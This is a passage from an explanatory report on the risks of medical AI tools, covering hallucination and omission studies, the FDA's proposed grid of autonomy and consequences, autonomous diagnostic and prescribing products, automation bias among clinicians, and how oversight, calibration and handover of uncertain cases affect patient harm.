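| Same explanation with a distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 47% | 2.3% |
| Results of a single search | 76.0% | 9.6% | 40% | 5.7% |
| Report from a multi-step search | 78.1% | 10.3% | 47% | 8.0% |

In a sixth condition, the researchers gave the models as much retrieved text as they could accept. Accuracy was 74.0%, barely better than with the question alone, and answers took 27 seconds instead of 18.

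These averages support a narrower claim than the paper's title. High-risk errors made up 40% to 47% of wrong answers in all five conditions, so they mostly fell as accuracy rose. The clearest exception is the multi-step search, which was more accurate than the single search but had more dangerous overconfidence (8.0% versus 5.7%). A hospital that compared the two on accuracy alone would choose the one that more often repeats a risky wrong answer. The clinician's explanations gave the best results, but the clinician knew the correct answers when writing them, so no hospital could expect the same results from a real search.

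High-risk errors were also concentrated in a few questions. Given only the question, 53% to 97% of the models made a high-risk error on each of the 15 worst questions. Those 15 questions accounted for more than a third of all high-risk errors, so a hospital whose test happened to leave them out would get a much more favourable result.

### The MHRA workshop on hallucinations

On 28 February 2025, the MHRA held an AI Airlock workshop on hallucinations with clinicians, regulators, AI experts and researchers. Participants discussed factual mistakes, invented content and nonsensical text, as well as answers that are correct but outside the product's intended scope. These out-of-scope answers come from the model's general knowledge, which nobody has assessed for medical use, and they are especially hard to identify because checking the facts reveals nothing wrong.

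The workshop's case study was SmartGuideline, a tool from AutoMedica that answers clinicians' questions using British guidelines. It produced no major hallucinations in 333 tests, while GPT-4o, now an old model, produced six in 80. But in 35 of its tests (10.5%), SmartGuideline wrongly responded that it lacked the information to answer, which GPT-4o never did. AutoMedica kept working on this problem after the workshop.

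Participants argued that omissions can be as harmful as hallucinations, especially if the clinician doesn't know that something is missing. SmartGuideline's omissions were milder, because a clinician can see when it gives no answer and look up the guideline instead.

Participants wanted makers to publish hallucination and omission rates, and the conditions that make these errors more likely. They suggested that tools cite their sources, show a confidence level and be able to answer "insufficient information". They also suggested that makers track model versions, set a limit on hallucinations before approval and monitor the rate afterwards. Participants thought a percentage alone was not enough, and that makers should also score how much each hallucination matters clinically.

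Some participants proposed sorting uses into three zones. In "No-Go Areas", where errors could be severe, language models would not be allowed to work without human oversight. In "Caution Zones", they could draft notes and summaries under supervision. "Safe Zones" would include administrative support, help with research and patient engagement. Patient engagement is too broad a category to be safe by default, since it includes ChatGPT Health, which tells patients how soon to seek care. The MHRA published the report without adopting any of these ideas as formal policy.

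### What makes the same error more harmful

The same wrong output can be harmless in one setting and fatal in another, depending largely on whether the person who reads it can recognise the error. If a system tells a patient with chest tightness to wait, a cardiologist may reject the advice, while the patient may feel relieved and follow it. Recognising the error lowers the probability of harm but not its severity, because an untreated heart attack is equally dangerous either way. Workshop participants said that current risk frameworks don't account for how well users can detect hallucinations. In its proposed risk grid, the FDA would also consider how independently a device acts, which affects whether anyone sees the error in time.

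The harm also depends on whether someone can undo the action. Staff can delete a draft prescription, and a nurse who opens a mislabelled message an hour later can often still reach the patient. Nobody can withdraw insulin once the patient has injected it, although sugar can counteract it if someone notices in time. An invented allergy is easy to delete from the original note, but staff may already have copied it into referral letters.

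A single fault can also reach many patients. A nurse who doesn't recognise "heaviness" as a sign of heart trouble affects only the patients whose messages she reads, but a software update could cause the same failure at 500 clinics. If each clinic missed 30 urgent messages before anyone noticed, and P2 were 10%, the delays would harm about 1,500 patients. Asgari and colleagues allow for this in their severity scale, where one death is "major" and several are "catastrophic". Their likelihood scale doesn't account for volume in the same way. An error is rated very unlikely if it occurs in fewer than 1% of outputs, but for a tool that handles 10,000 messages a month, that could mean almost 100 errors.

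## Deciding how much to automate

The harm from a missed message depends partly on the degree of automation, which is how far a system directs or takes an action without a person's decision. If a clinic's tool only sorts the queue, staff can still find the message that afternoon, but if the tool answers patients and closes their messages, nobody at the clinic may ever read it. A clinic can change the degree of automation without changing the model.

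### Scales of automation

The FDA's discussion paper describes four categories of software, given here as the law firm Crowell & Moring lists them. Informational/Non-Directive software could show a patient her risk of a future heart attack, and Informational/Action-Directing software could urge her to go to the emergency department. Action-Taking/HCP-Supervised software could prepare a prescription for a doctor or other health care professional (HCP) to approve, and Action-Taking/Fully Autonomous software could send the prescription straight to the pharmacy.

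*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. Designers can automate each function to a different level, from 1 (the person does everything) to 10 (the computer decides and acts without regard to the person). At level 4, the computer suggests one option. At level 5, it carries out the suggestion if the person approves. At level 6, it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts, and at level 7, it acts first and then informs the person.

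The FDA's supervised position could cover levels 5, 6 and 7, which have very different effects in a busy clinic. If the message tool proposes to close a message and the nurse is too busy to look, the message stays open at level 5 but closes at level 6 when the time runs out. A scale from the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) separates these cases. A "human in the loop" approves each action before it happens, while a "human on the loop" supervises a system that acts independently, stepping in if needed.

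The FDA's axis depends more on how strongly an output pushes the reader. "You could see a doctor about this" and "Go to hospital now" might both be single suggestions at level 4, but the second is much more directive. According to Arnold & Porter, the FDA recognises that directiveness may be a continuum rather than two categories.

### The FDA's two-axis grid

The other axis of the FDA's grid is how serious the consequences of relying on a wrong output would be, from limited to severe. Risk rises along both axes, and the evidence the FDA expects would rise with it. A function that only gives information can rank as riskier than one that acts, if its mistakes would be much worse. The table gives the FDA's examples, as Crowell & Moring and Innolitics describe them. The last column adds a possible harm for each.

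| Function | Activity | How the FDA treats it | Possible harm from an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score the risk of a future cardiovascular event | Non-directive information | Lowest position on the activity axis | Patient misses preventive treatment |
| Recommend hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Information | Low risk | Rash lasts longer |
| Advise whether to go to hospital with chest pain | Information, often directive | High risk | Untreated heart attack |
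| Advise on adjusting long-acting insulin | Information, often directive | High risk | Dangerously low blood sugar |
| Prescribe antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Autonomous action | Lower risk than the stroke example | Allergic reaction |
| Start orders for a clot-dissolving drug in stroke | Autonomous action | Higher risk than the strep example | Bleeding in the brain |

In the strep example, a laboratory test has already confirmed the infection, so the software has less to get wrong. Diagnosing the infection from a description of a sore throat would be harder, even though the action at the end would be the same.

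Lenz compares the two axes with the probability and severity of harm in ISO 14971. As a device becomes more autonomous, people have fewer chances to stop an error before it harms someone, so the probability of harm rises. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because the activity axis doesn't include how often the device is wrong. Two tools can have the same position on the grid even if one makes a hundred times as many errors as the other.

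The second axis, consequences, doesn't match severity exactly either. The FDA is considering moving some functions, including laboratory-type tests and measurements, up this axis because users can't check them. Innolitics says the same may apply to functions that patients use. But a user's inability to recognise an error raises the probability of harm, not its severity, so makers who already keep an ISO 14971 risk file would need to avoid counting this factor twice.

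### Three versions of the message tool

Suppose the clinic considers three versions of its tool, each of which misses 1% of the 200 urgent messages a month. The first sorts the queue, and staff read every message by closing time. The second also tells patients with "routine" messages that they can wait, but staff still read them later. The third tells those patients to wait and closes their messages, so staff never see them.

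On the FDA's grid, telling a patient to wait is action-directing, and closing the message is fully autonomous. Sorting is harder to place because the tool gives staff a label, which is information, but also changes the order in which they see patients. All three versions could have severe consequences, because any missed message might describe a heart attack.

The table uses the earlier assumption that 10% of missed patients come to harm if nobody corrects the error in time. It also assumes that staff or patients correct 90% of misses when the tool only sorts, but 50% when it has reassured the patient, who is then less likely to phone or go to hospital. These figures are illustrative.

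| Version | Misses corrected in time | Expected patients harmed | Miss rate needed to match sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorts the queue | 90% | 1 every 50 months | 1% |
| Tells the patient to wait | 50% | 1 every 10 months | 0.2% |
| Closes the message | 0% | 1 every 5 months | 0.1% |

By the rule of three, testers would need about 300 urgent messages without a miss to support the 1% limit, 1,500 for 0.2% and 3,000 for 0.1%. In this example, the clinic needs ten times as much evidence to close messages as to sort them to keep the expected harm the same. The extra testing might still be worthwhile. If staff take a minute to handle each of the 9,800 routine messages, closing them automatically could free up to 163 hours a month, some of which could go to patients who are waiting.

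The clinic also needs to measure how often staff correct the tool's misses. If they correct only half of them when the tool sorts the queue, sorting is no safer than the second version.

### Objections to the grid

The grid ranks functions by risk, but Covington points out that the FDA describes several testing methods without saying how much scrutiny it might expect in each region of the grid. A maker can tell that closing messages is riskier than sorting them, but not whether closing them calls for a review of old cases or a randomised trial.

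Covington also finds it unclear how the grid relates to the existing device classes, which run from Class I (low risk) to Class III (high risk). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce opposes a direct link, arguing that the law already sets a device's class and route to market, and that the grid should only inform risk management and the evidence a maker needs. Otherwise, the grid could become a new classification system without any change in the law. The FDA could address both concerns by explaining how the two systems relate without making one determine the other.

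A product's place on the grid doesn't determine whether it is legally a medical device. Arnold & Porter describes a related test in the FDA's January 2026 guidance on clinical decision support, which is software that helps professionals make decisions. Its criteria include whether the software supports a professional's judgement instead of replacing it, and whether the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation. These criteria overlap with the grid's two axes but don't match them exactly.

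The Chamber also says the FDA's description gives makers and reviewers no consistent basis for placing a device on either axis. The sorting tool is hard to place, which supports this objection. The Chamber asks for objective criteria and worked examples, and warns against sharp jumps in requirements between categories. If a slightly more directive product needed a clinical trial, makers would have a reason to design products that avoid the stricter category instead of reducing the risk. A maker of the message tool could replace "You can wait until Monday" with "Messages like yours are usually routine" and leave patients just as likely to wait.

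For that reason, the effect of wording matters more than its form. The FDA asks whether the wording, specificity and personalisation of an output should affect its risk, according to Mondaq. The Chamber and Innolitics both understand the FDA to have already said that the disputed "talk to your doctor" disclaimer doesn't make advice less directive. The Chamber agrees, but says makers also need to know what would count as non-directive. A maker could test the disclaimer by showing similar patients the same advice with or without it and counting how many in each group contact a doctor.

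Another dispute is whether to treat products as higher risk simply because patients use them. The Chamber opposes this, and contrasts a tool that collects information for a future appointment with one that recommends an immediate change of medication. The distinction is fair, but it depends on the appointment taking place soon enough, because a summary of worsening chest pain does little good if the doctor first reads it three weeks later.

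### An autonomous eye test

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy and gives a result without a clinician interpreting the images. It either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in 12 months. The software is not generative, and it does one narrow task for adults with diabetes who have not been diagnosed with retinopathy.

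Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) enrolled 900 people at ten primary care sites for the main trial, reported in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*. Ordinary staff at the sites photographed their eyes after brief training, and an independent reading centre graded more detailed images of the same eyes. The software gave a result for 819 (96%) of the 852 people whose images the centre could grade.

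The software detected 173 of the 198 people with more than mild retinopathy (87%) and correctly cleared 556 of the 621 without it (90%). The targets set in advance were 85% and 82.5%. It missed 25 people, or about one in 23 of those it cleared. The disease usually progresses slowly, so a test the following year gives many of them another chance to be diagnosed, but only if they return for it. A similar miss rate would be much harder to accept for heart attacks.

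A later trial tested whether the software got more patients examined. In *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, Wolf and colleagues (2024) randomised 164 people aged 8 to 21 to an immediate AI test at their diabetes clinic or a referral to an eye specialist. Everyone in the AI group completed an eye examination within six months, compared with 22% of the referral group. Of the 25 people with an abnormal AI result, 16 (64%) went on to see a specialist. The trial did not measure whether participants kept their sight. The FDA had authorised the software for adults, and most participants were younger.

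### Chest X-rays with and without a radiologist

ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European certification in 2022 to report some normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. It issues a report only when it is highly confident that an X-ray is normal, and radiologists report the rest.

Plesner and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, ran the software on past X-rays from 1,529 patients at Danish hospitals and compared its results with the judgement of specialist chest radiologists. The software classified 99.1% of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays as unsuitable for automatic reporting. The original hospital reports identified only about 72% of abnormal X-rays, though the radiologists who wrote them may have left out minor or long-standing findings they considered unimportant.

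The software was so cautious that it cleared only 120 of the 429 normal X-rays, which would have saved radiologists from reporting on 7.8% of all the X-rays. It also cleared ten abnormal ones, including one that the specialists considered critical. Although its sensitivity was 99.1%, about one in 13 of the X-rays it cleared was abnormal, because most of these hospital patients had abnormal X-rays. Among healthier people, the same error rates would make that share much smaller. A hospital therefore can't judge automatic reporting from its sensitivity alone.

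American radiologists were sceptical of such tools early on. Diagnostic Imaging's *Radiology Leaders Urge Proceeding with Caution with Autonomous AI* describes a letter that the American College of Radiology and the Radiological Society of North America sent to the FDA after the agency's workshop on AI in medical imaging. The two groups wrote that autonomous tools were not yet safe and that developers had not tested them enough. The Danish results address part of that objection for one narrow task, but the researchers used old images and no patient's care depended on the result.

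Generative tools that draft reports cover more findings but leave the final decision to a radiologist. The two chest X-ray products with the FDA's Breakthrough designation, from Aidoc and a subsidiary of Radiology Partners, work this way. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang et al., 2025) compared 11,980 X-ray reports that radiologists at an American hospital system wrote using a similar tool's drafts with the same number written without them. Reports took an average of 160 seconds with the drafts and 189 without, and peer reviewers who checked 800 reports found no significant difference in clinical accuracy. That sample is too small to rule out a difference in rare, dangerous errors.

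These results apply to radiologists working with drafts, not to the drafts alone. Digital Health Insights quotes the FDA as saying that, depending on the device's intended use, the right comparison may be the combined performance of clinician and device, or the device in a fully autonomous workflow. A hospital that removed the radiologist would need new evidence even if it kept the same software.

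### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026 Utah announced a trial in which software from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. The state allowed this under a programme that can relax its rules for companies testing AI. The software asks patients about their condition and can renew about 190 common medicines for long-term illnesses. The trial excludes injections and controlled drugs, such as opioid painkillers and many treatments for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder.

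Renewing a prescription is a narrower task than writing a new one, because a clinician has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug. But the software still has to detect when the patient's circumstances have changed. If a woman taking a blood pressure drug that can harm a fetus becomes pregnant, renewing the prescription could be a serious error.

Doctronic's main published evidence at the launch came from 500 urgent care cases, not prescription renewals. The company reported that its treatment plans agreed with clinicians' plans in 99.2% of the cases and that its leading diagnosis agreed with theirs in 81%. Urgent care patients usually have a new complaint, whereas a patient renewing a prescription may have none. The 99.2% agreement is therefore weak evidence that the software can identify the few renewals it should refuse.

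The trial's design provides more relevant evidence because doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the software can act alone in that class. If they find no serious errors in 250, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.2% on the error rate. At that rate, 10,000 later renewals could include 120 serious errors. The review can catch common faults before the software acts alone, but it can't rule out rare ones. It also provides little evidence about unusual patients, such as those whose kidneys have recently begun to fail, if few of them are among the first 250.

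Greater automation also raises the question of who pays for errors. Doctronic obtained malpractice insurance that covers the software. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that provider groups want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for safety and performance, because the companies are best placed to evaluate their products. That argument is strongest when no clinician sees the output, and weaker when a hospital uses the software on patients its stated purpose doesn't cover.

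### How permission can widen

The eye test, X-ray software and Utah trial all limit autonomy to a small part of a clinician's work. IDx-DR checks for one disease, ChestLink reports only X-rays it considers clearly normal, and Doctronic's software continues treatment that someone else started. Narrow tasks also make error rates easier to measure. Testers can count missed cases of retinopathy, but would struggle to count everything that could go wrong in an open-ended consultation.

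The clinic could gradually let its own tool do more in a similar way. After staff have checked several hundred of the tool's proposed closures, the clinic might start by letting it close only messages that ask about opening hours. The tool could hold each message for a day before closing it, so that a nurse can step in. If the error rate stays below an agreed limit, the clinic could add another type of message and repeat the checks. Success with opening hours would not justify letting the tool close messages about symptoms, because it could make different kinds of mistakes with them.

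An action is reversible only if someone notices the error in time. Staff can easily reopen a closed message, but they have no reason to if nobody knows it was urgent. Innolitics reports that the FDA's proposed tests for agents (systems that plan and carry out several steps) would check whether a human approves irreversible actions before the agent takes them. For the message tool, approval has to come before the patient loses the chance of timely treatment, which may happen hours before anyone closes the message. UpDoc's 20% cap on each change in insulin dose instead limits how much harm one wrong action can do.

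Regulators can also stage the release of a whole product. MedTech Dive describes an FDA pilot called TEMPO, which exempts companies from premarket authorisation requirements while they collect real-world data. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent. The pilot lets the FDA learn from actual use, but it exposes patients to products before the usual review. A staged release therefore needs a limit on the number of patients and an agreed result that would stop it.

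### When waiting is the greater harm

The more autonomous versions of the message tool need more evidence because staff read every message the same day if the tool doesn't act. Greater autonomy may not require more evidence when the alternative is a long delay or no care.

An imperfect autonomous test can help more patients than a better examination that most of them never have. Suppose, for example, that 100 young people have retinopathy that needs a specialist. If all are referred for an eye examination and 22% attend, specialists see 22 of them. If all 100 take the AI eye test instead, and it detects 87% of cases, and 64% of those detected attend a specialist appointment, specialists see about 56. This is a rough estimate because it combines results from adults and young people.

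Automated defibrillators are a more urgent example. They analyse the heart's rhythm to determine whether a shock is appropriate, and some models deliver it without anyone pressing a button. An unnecessary shock could be dangerous, but automating the decision is justified because a person in cardiac arrest may die before a doctor arrives. Makers still have to show that their devices recognise the relevant rhythms accurately.

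A similar case could arise at the clinic on weekends, when nobody reads the portal. Suppose 2,000 messages arrive on weekends each month, 40 of them urgent, and waiting until Monday harms 10% of the patients who sent urgent messages, or four a month. The clinic could let the tool tell patients with urgent messages to go to hospital. Even if it caught only 80% of them, and all of those patients followed the advice in time, the expected harm would fall from four patients a month to 0.8. A 20% miss rate would be unacceptable on a weekday, but on weekends it is much better than leaving every message until Monday. Testers would also need far fewer urgent messages to show that the miss rate is below 20% than to show that it is below 1%.

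The benefit depends on what the tool tells everyone else. If it tells them they can wait, the eight patients it misses may abandon their plans to seek help. If that raises their risk of harm from 10% to 30%, an average of 2.4 patients a month would be harmed, and the clinic would lose half the benefit. It would be safer for the tool to tell them only that nobody will read their message until Monday and how to get urgent help.

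False alarms also cause problems. If the tool wrongly sent 5% of the 1,960 patients with routine messages to hospital, that would be 98 unnecessary visits a month, and the local emergency department might not cope. The clinic could reduce the number of unnecessary visits by directing less certain cases to a telephone nurse, but it would then also have to check how long patients wait for the nurse to answer.

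## Whether clinician review and handover catch errors

The comparison of three versions of the message tool assumed that staff or patients would correct 90%, 50% or none of its misses. In practice, review is a safety barrier with its own failure rate:

errors that reach patients = errors made × share of errors that reviewers miss

Reviewers can't catch errors in messages they don't read. Each month, the tool fails to mark two of the clinic's 200 urgent messages. A nurse who checks only the marked messages catches neither. If she also reads a random tenth of the unmarked messages, she catches one missed urgent message every five months on average, assuming she recognises every urgent message she reads. This extra reading takes about 16 hours a month at a minute per message.

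Reviewers also miss errors in outputs they do read. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 primary care physicians edited AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the physicians missed two thirds of these on average. Only one physician corrected all four, yet 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy. At that rate, if a clinic's tool drafted ten harmful replies a month, about seven would reach patients.

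A second doctor who independently missed two thirds of the seven would leave between four and five. But doctors, like graders, can make the same mistakes as each other, and each faulty draft was missed by at least 13 of the 20 physicians.

Human review can catch most errors. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes, cites a study in which human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, so about one in eight got through. A warning missing from a fluent reply is harder to spot than a misheard word, which often looks wrong on the page.

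The share of errors that reviewers miss can also change when the tool improves. Suppose a tool makes 20 errors a month and reviewers miss 40% of them, so eight reach patients. A better version makes ten, but reviewers who see fewer errors pay less attention and miss 70%, so seven reach patients. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) warns that readers may be more vigilant in experiments with an unusually high share of cancers, and that correction rates from such experiments are not estimates for routine screening.

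### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite other evidence that should lead a person to reject it. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found a very large effect in an early experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks. What appeared to be an AI system suggested a rating for each mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

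| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures compare wrong suggestions with right ones rather than with no suggestions, so part of each gap comes from the help the right suggestions gave. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, adds that the AI was simulated, so the experiment measured how readers respond to what they believe is AI advice, not how they work with a real product.

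Experience may protect readers more in other tasks. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms (weak, bulging arteries), with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without it.

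In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the English breast screening programme examined 60 cases without AI, then examined them again at least six weeks later with a commercial AI product. On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

When the AI wrongly marked something harmless in 14 cases with healthy breasts, readers' specificity instead rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal scan that six of the ten readers marked as suspicious without the AI, but only two marked with it. The AI had given its prompts on that scan low scores of 10 and 35 out of 100, which may have reassured readers.

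Why readers missed more cancers is less clear. They moved their gaze to new points slightly less often on the cancers the AI had missed (0.44 fixations a second instead of 0.47), but this change seems too small to explain a 32-point fall by itself. All ten readers worked without AI first, so the order of the rounds could also have affected the results.

Radiologists may still do better with AI overall. Suppose a product misses 10% of cancers, and radiologists' sensitivity on those falls from 71% to 39%. They then miss 3.2 more of every 100 cancers, so they find more cancers overall if the AI helps them detect at least four more among the other 90. *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* (Pesapane, 2026) cites a study from the same month in which AI raised the cancer detection rate of general radiologists towards that of specialists. RSNA reported a smaller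 benefit in a 2025 study of 12 radiologists and 150 women. The radiologists' overall detection accuracy was higher with AI, but there was no evidence of a difference in average sensitivity or specificity.

Doctors are also vulnerable to faulty advice from language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations for half of the physicians.

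Physicians offered the unaltered advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those offered the faulty advice, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without inserted errors, the faulty advice lowered scores on the other three by about 28 points. Using the advice was optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted it, so the effect on those who did may have been larger.

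The doctors' AI training did not prevent automation bias, but a warning beside each recommendation might reduce it. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 physicians with AI training saw advice from ChatGPT-5.1 that contained deliberate errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light and an accuracy rating. The researchers calculated this rating by averaging the ratings of three language models from different families. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

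The cues may work less well on errors that a model makes itself. The researchers had inserted the errors in the study, so the three rating models were not especially likely to share them. If all three rated a model's own error as correct, the traffic light would be green, and the doctor might look less carefully than with no cue.

In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), lists of possible diagnoses from a language model improved the performance of less experienced physicians but not of specialists. Biased responses markedly reduced this improvement. A clinic therefore can't decide who should use a tool based on users' experience alone, because the junior staff who may benefit most from correct advice may also be most at risk from wrong advice.

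### Loss of skill

Reviewers may also become worse at the task itself if they stop doing it unaided. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied this at four Polish endoscopy centres in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. The centres had introduced AI that highlights possible polyps on the colonoscopy video. Doctors then used it for some examinations but not others, depending on the date.

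Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers suggested that regular use of AI had made the doctors less attentive when working without it.

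The study can't rule out other causes, because the researchers did not randomise doctors to work with or without AI and other conditions could have changed between the two periods. Venet Osmani, a professor at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 when those with AI are included, so doctors may have been more tired. The detection rate with AI was 25.3%, also lower than the rate before AI was introduced, even though such software usually raises detection. This supports his doubt that dependence on AI caused the decline. Something else, such as workload or a different mix of patients, may have lowered detection both with and without AI.

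Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill, but long enough to change a habit. Every few months, a clinic could test its nurses by having them sort a sample of messages without the tool's labels. If they recognised a smaller share of the urgent messages each time, the clinic could no longer rely on its original estimate of the share they miss.

### What makes checking possible

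People need enough time to check an AI system's output. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that physicians may spend more time editing AI-drafted replies than writing their own. The researchers analysed 146,000 conversations between patients and their doctors at a rural health system. A doctor who has two minutes for a reply that needs four will either fall behind or check it less before sending it.

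Editing records show how much staff change AI-written notes, but not how carefully they read them. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians changed a median of 9% of the words in 960 AI-written notes and left 143 (14.9%) unedited. Some of the unedited notes may have needed no changes. To find out how many errors reviewers miss, a hospital has to compare signed notes with recordings, or insert known errors in a simulation as Biro and colleagues did.

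Reviewers also need information that doesn't come from the AI. A nurse has to read the patient's message to judge the tool's label or notice what its summary left out. Pesapane recommends that radiologists form their own reading before they open the AI's output, so that it doesn't influence them. This keeps the second opinion independent but gives up most of the time the tool was meant to save.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. An explanation from the AI is not independent information. According to the review, explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

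Quotes from a trusted source could help clinicians check AI outputs faster. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 14 language models could support each clinical claim with an exact quote from a guideline. The test used 222 synthetic questions based on four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. Every model received the same retrieved sections, so differences in the search could not affect the comparison.

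The researchers first counted the claims that had a word-for-word quote, allowing for small formatting differences. A language model then judged whether the quotes supported every point of the claim. Its judgments agreed closely with those of two of the researchers on 70 cases. Finally, the same model searched the retrieved sections for missing support. The table gives the results for six of the 14 models.

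| Share of claims | With an exact quote | Fully supported by the quotes | Fully supported after the further search |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| gpt-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| gemini-3.8-flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| claude-opus-5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| kimi-k3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| claude-haiku-4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Most models could copy a quote accurately, but many chose quotes that covered only part of the claim. In one answer, claude-opus-5 advised counselling a pregnant patient about taking low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks. The quote supported the dose and the reason for taking it, but not the starting week. A hurried clinician who saw an accurate quote from a respected guideline might accept the timing too.

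Claude-opus-5 made about three claims per answer, so a reader could fully check only about one of them from its quotes. Longer sentences explain only part of its low score. The further search found most of the missing support, which suggests that these models often took the extra details from the guidelines but didn't quote the right passage. Telling the models to quote support for every point improved most of their results, but a gap remained.

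The conditions were favourable because the researchers knew the guidelines contained the answers. They also stress that a fully supported claim can still be out of date or wrong for the patient. Quotes also can't reveal omissions, which made up most of the potentially severe errors in Wu and colleagues' study of treatment advice.

### What the EU requires of human oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires makers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They should also stay aware of automation bias. A separate article requires the organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence,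 training and authority.

The Act treats an AI medical device as high-risk if it needs a notified body's assessment. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, including medical devices, and from 2 December 2027 for other high-risk systems.

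Article 14 doesn't set the share of errors that overseers must catch. A maker could give doctors clear instructions, training materials and a button to reject each draft, and the doctors might still miss two thirds of the faulty drafts. The trial in Pakistan suggests that awareness of automation bias is also a weak safeguard by itself, since its physicians had been trained to evaluate AI output critically and still followed bad advice.

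### Choosing which cases to hand over

A clinic can have the system hand over the cases it is most likely to get wrong, passing them to a person instead of answering them, so that people don't have to check everything. If the person doesn't see the AI's suggested answer, a wrong suggestion can't influence them.

To choose which cases to pass to a clinician, the system needs a measure of its confidence. Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If the message tool is well calibrated and gives 1,000 labels with 90% confidence, about 900 of them should be correct. Testers can check this by grouping labels by confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with its accuracy.

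OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) showed that a model can lose good calibration during development. After the first stage of training, the model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy. They matched much less closely after the further training that made it a better assistant. A developer therefore has to test the calibration of the finished product.

Handover based on confidence requires the tool to be less confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones, and calibration alone does not ensure this. At this clinic, where 98% of messages are routine, the tool would be perfectly calibrated if it gave every message a 98% chance of being routine. But its confidence would be useless for deciding which messages to hand over, because it would be the same for a repeat prescription and a heart attack.

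A risk–coverage curve plots a system's error rate against the share of cases it answers. Testers rank the cases by the system's confidence, let it answer only the most confident ones, and calculate the error rate among those. For the message tool, the results might look like this if missed urgent messages count as errors and staff recognise every urgent message handed to them.

| Share answered by the tool | Urgent messages missed a month | Misses per 10,000 answered | Staff time a month |
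|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 hours |
| 95% | 1.2 | 1.3 | 8 hours |
| 90% | 0.8 | 0.9 | 17 hours |
| 80% | 0.5 | 0.6 | 33 hours |

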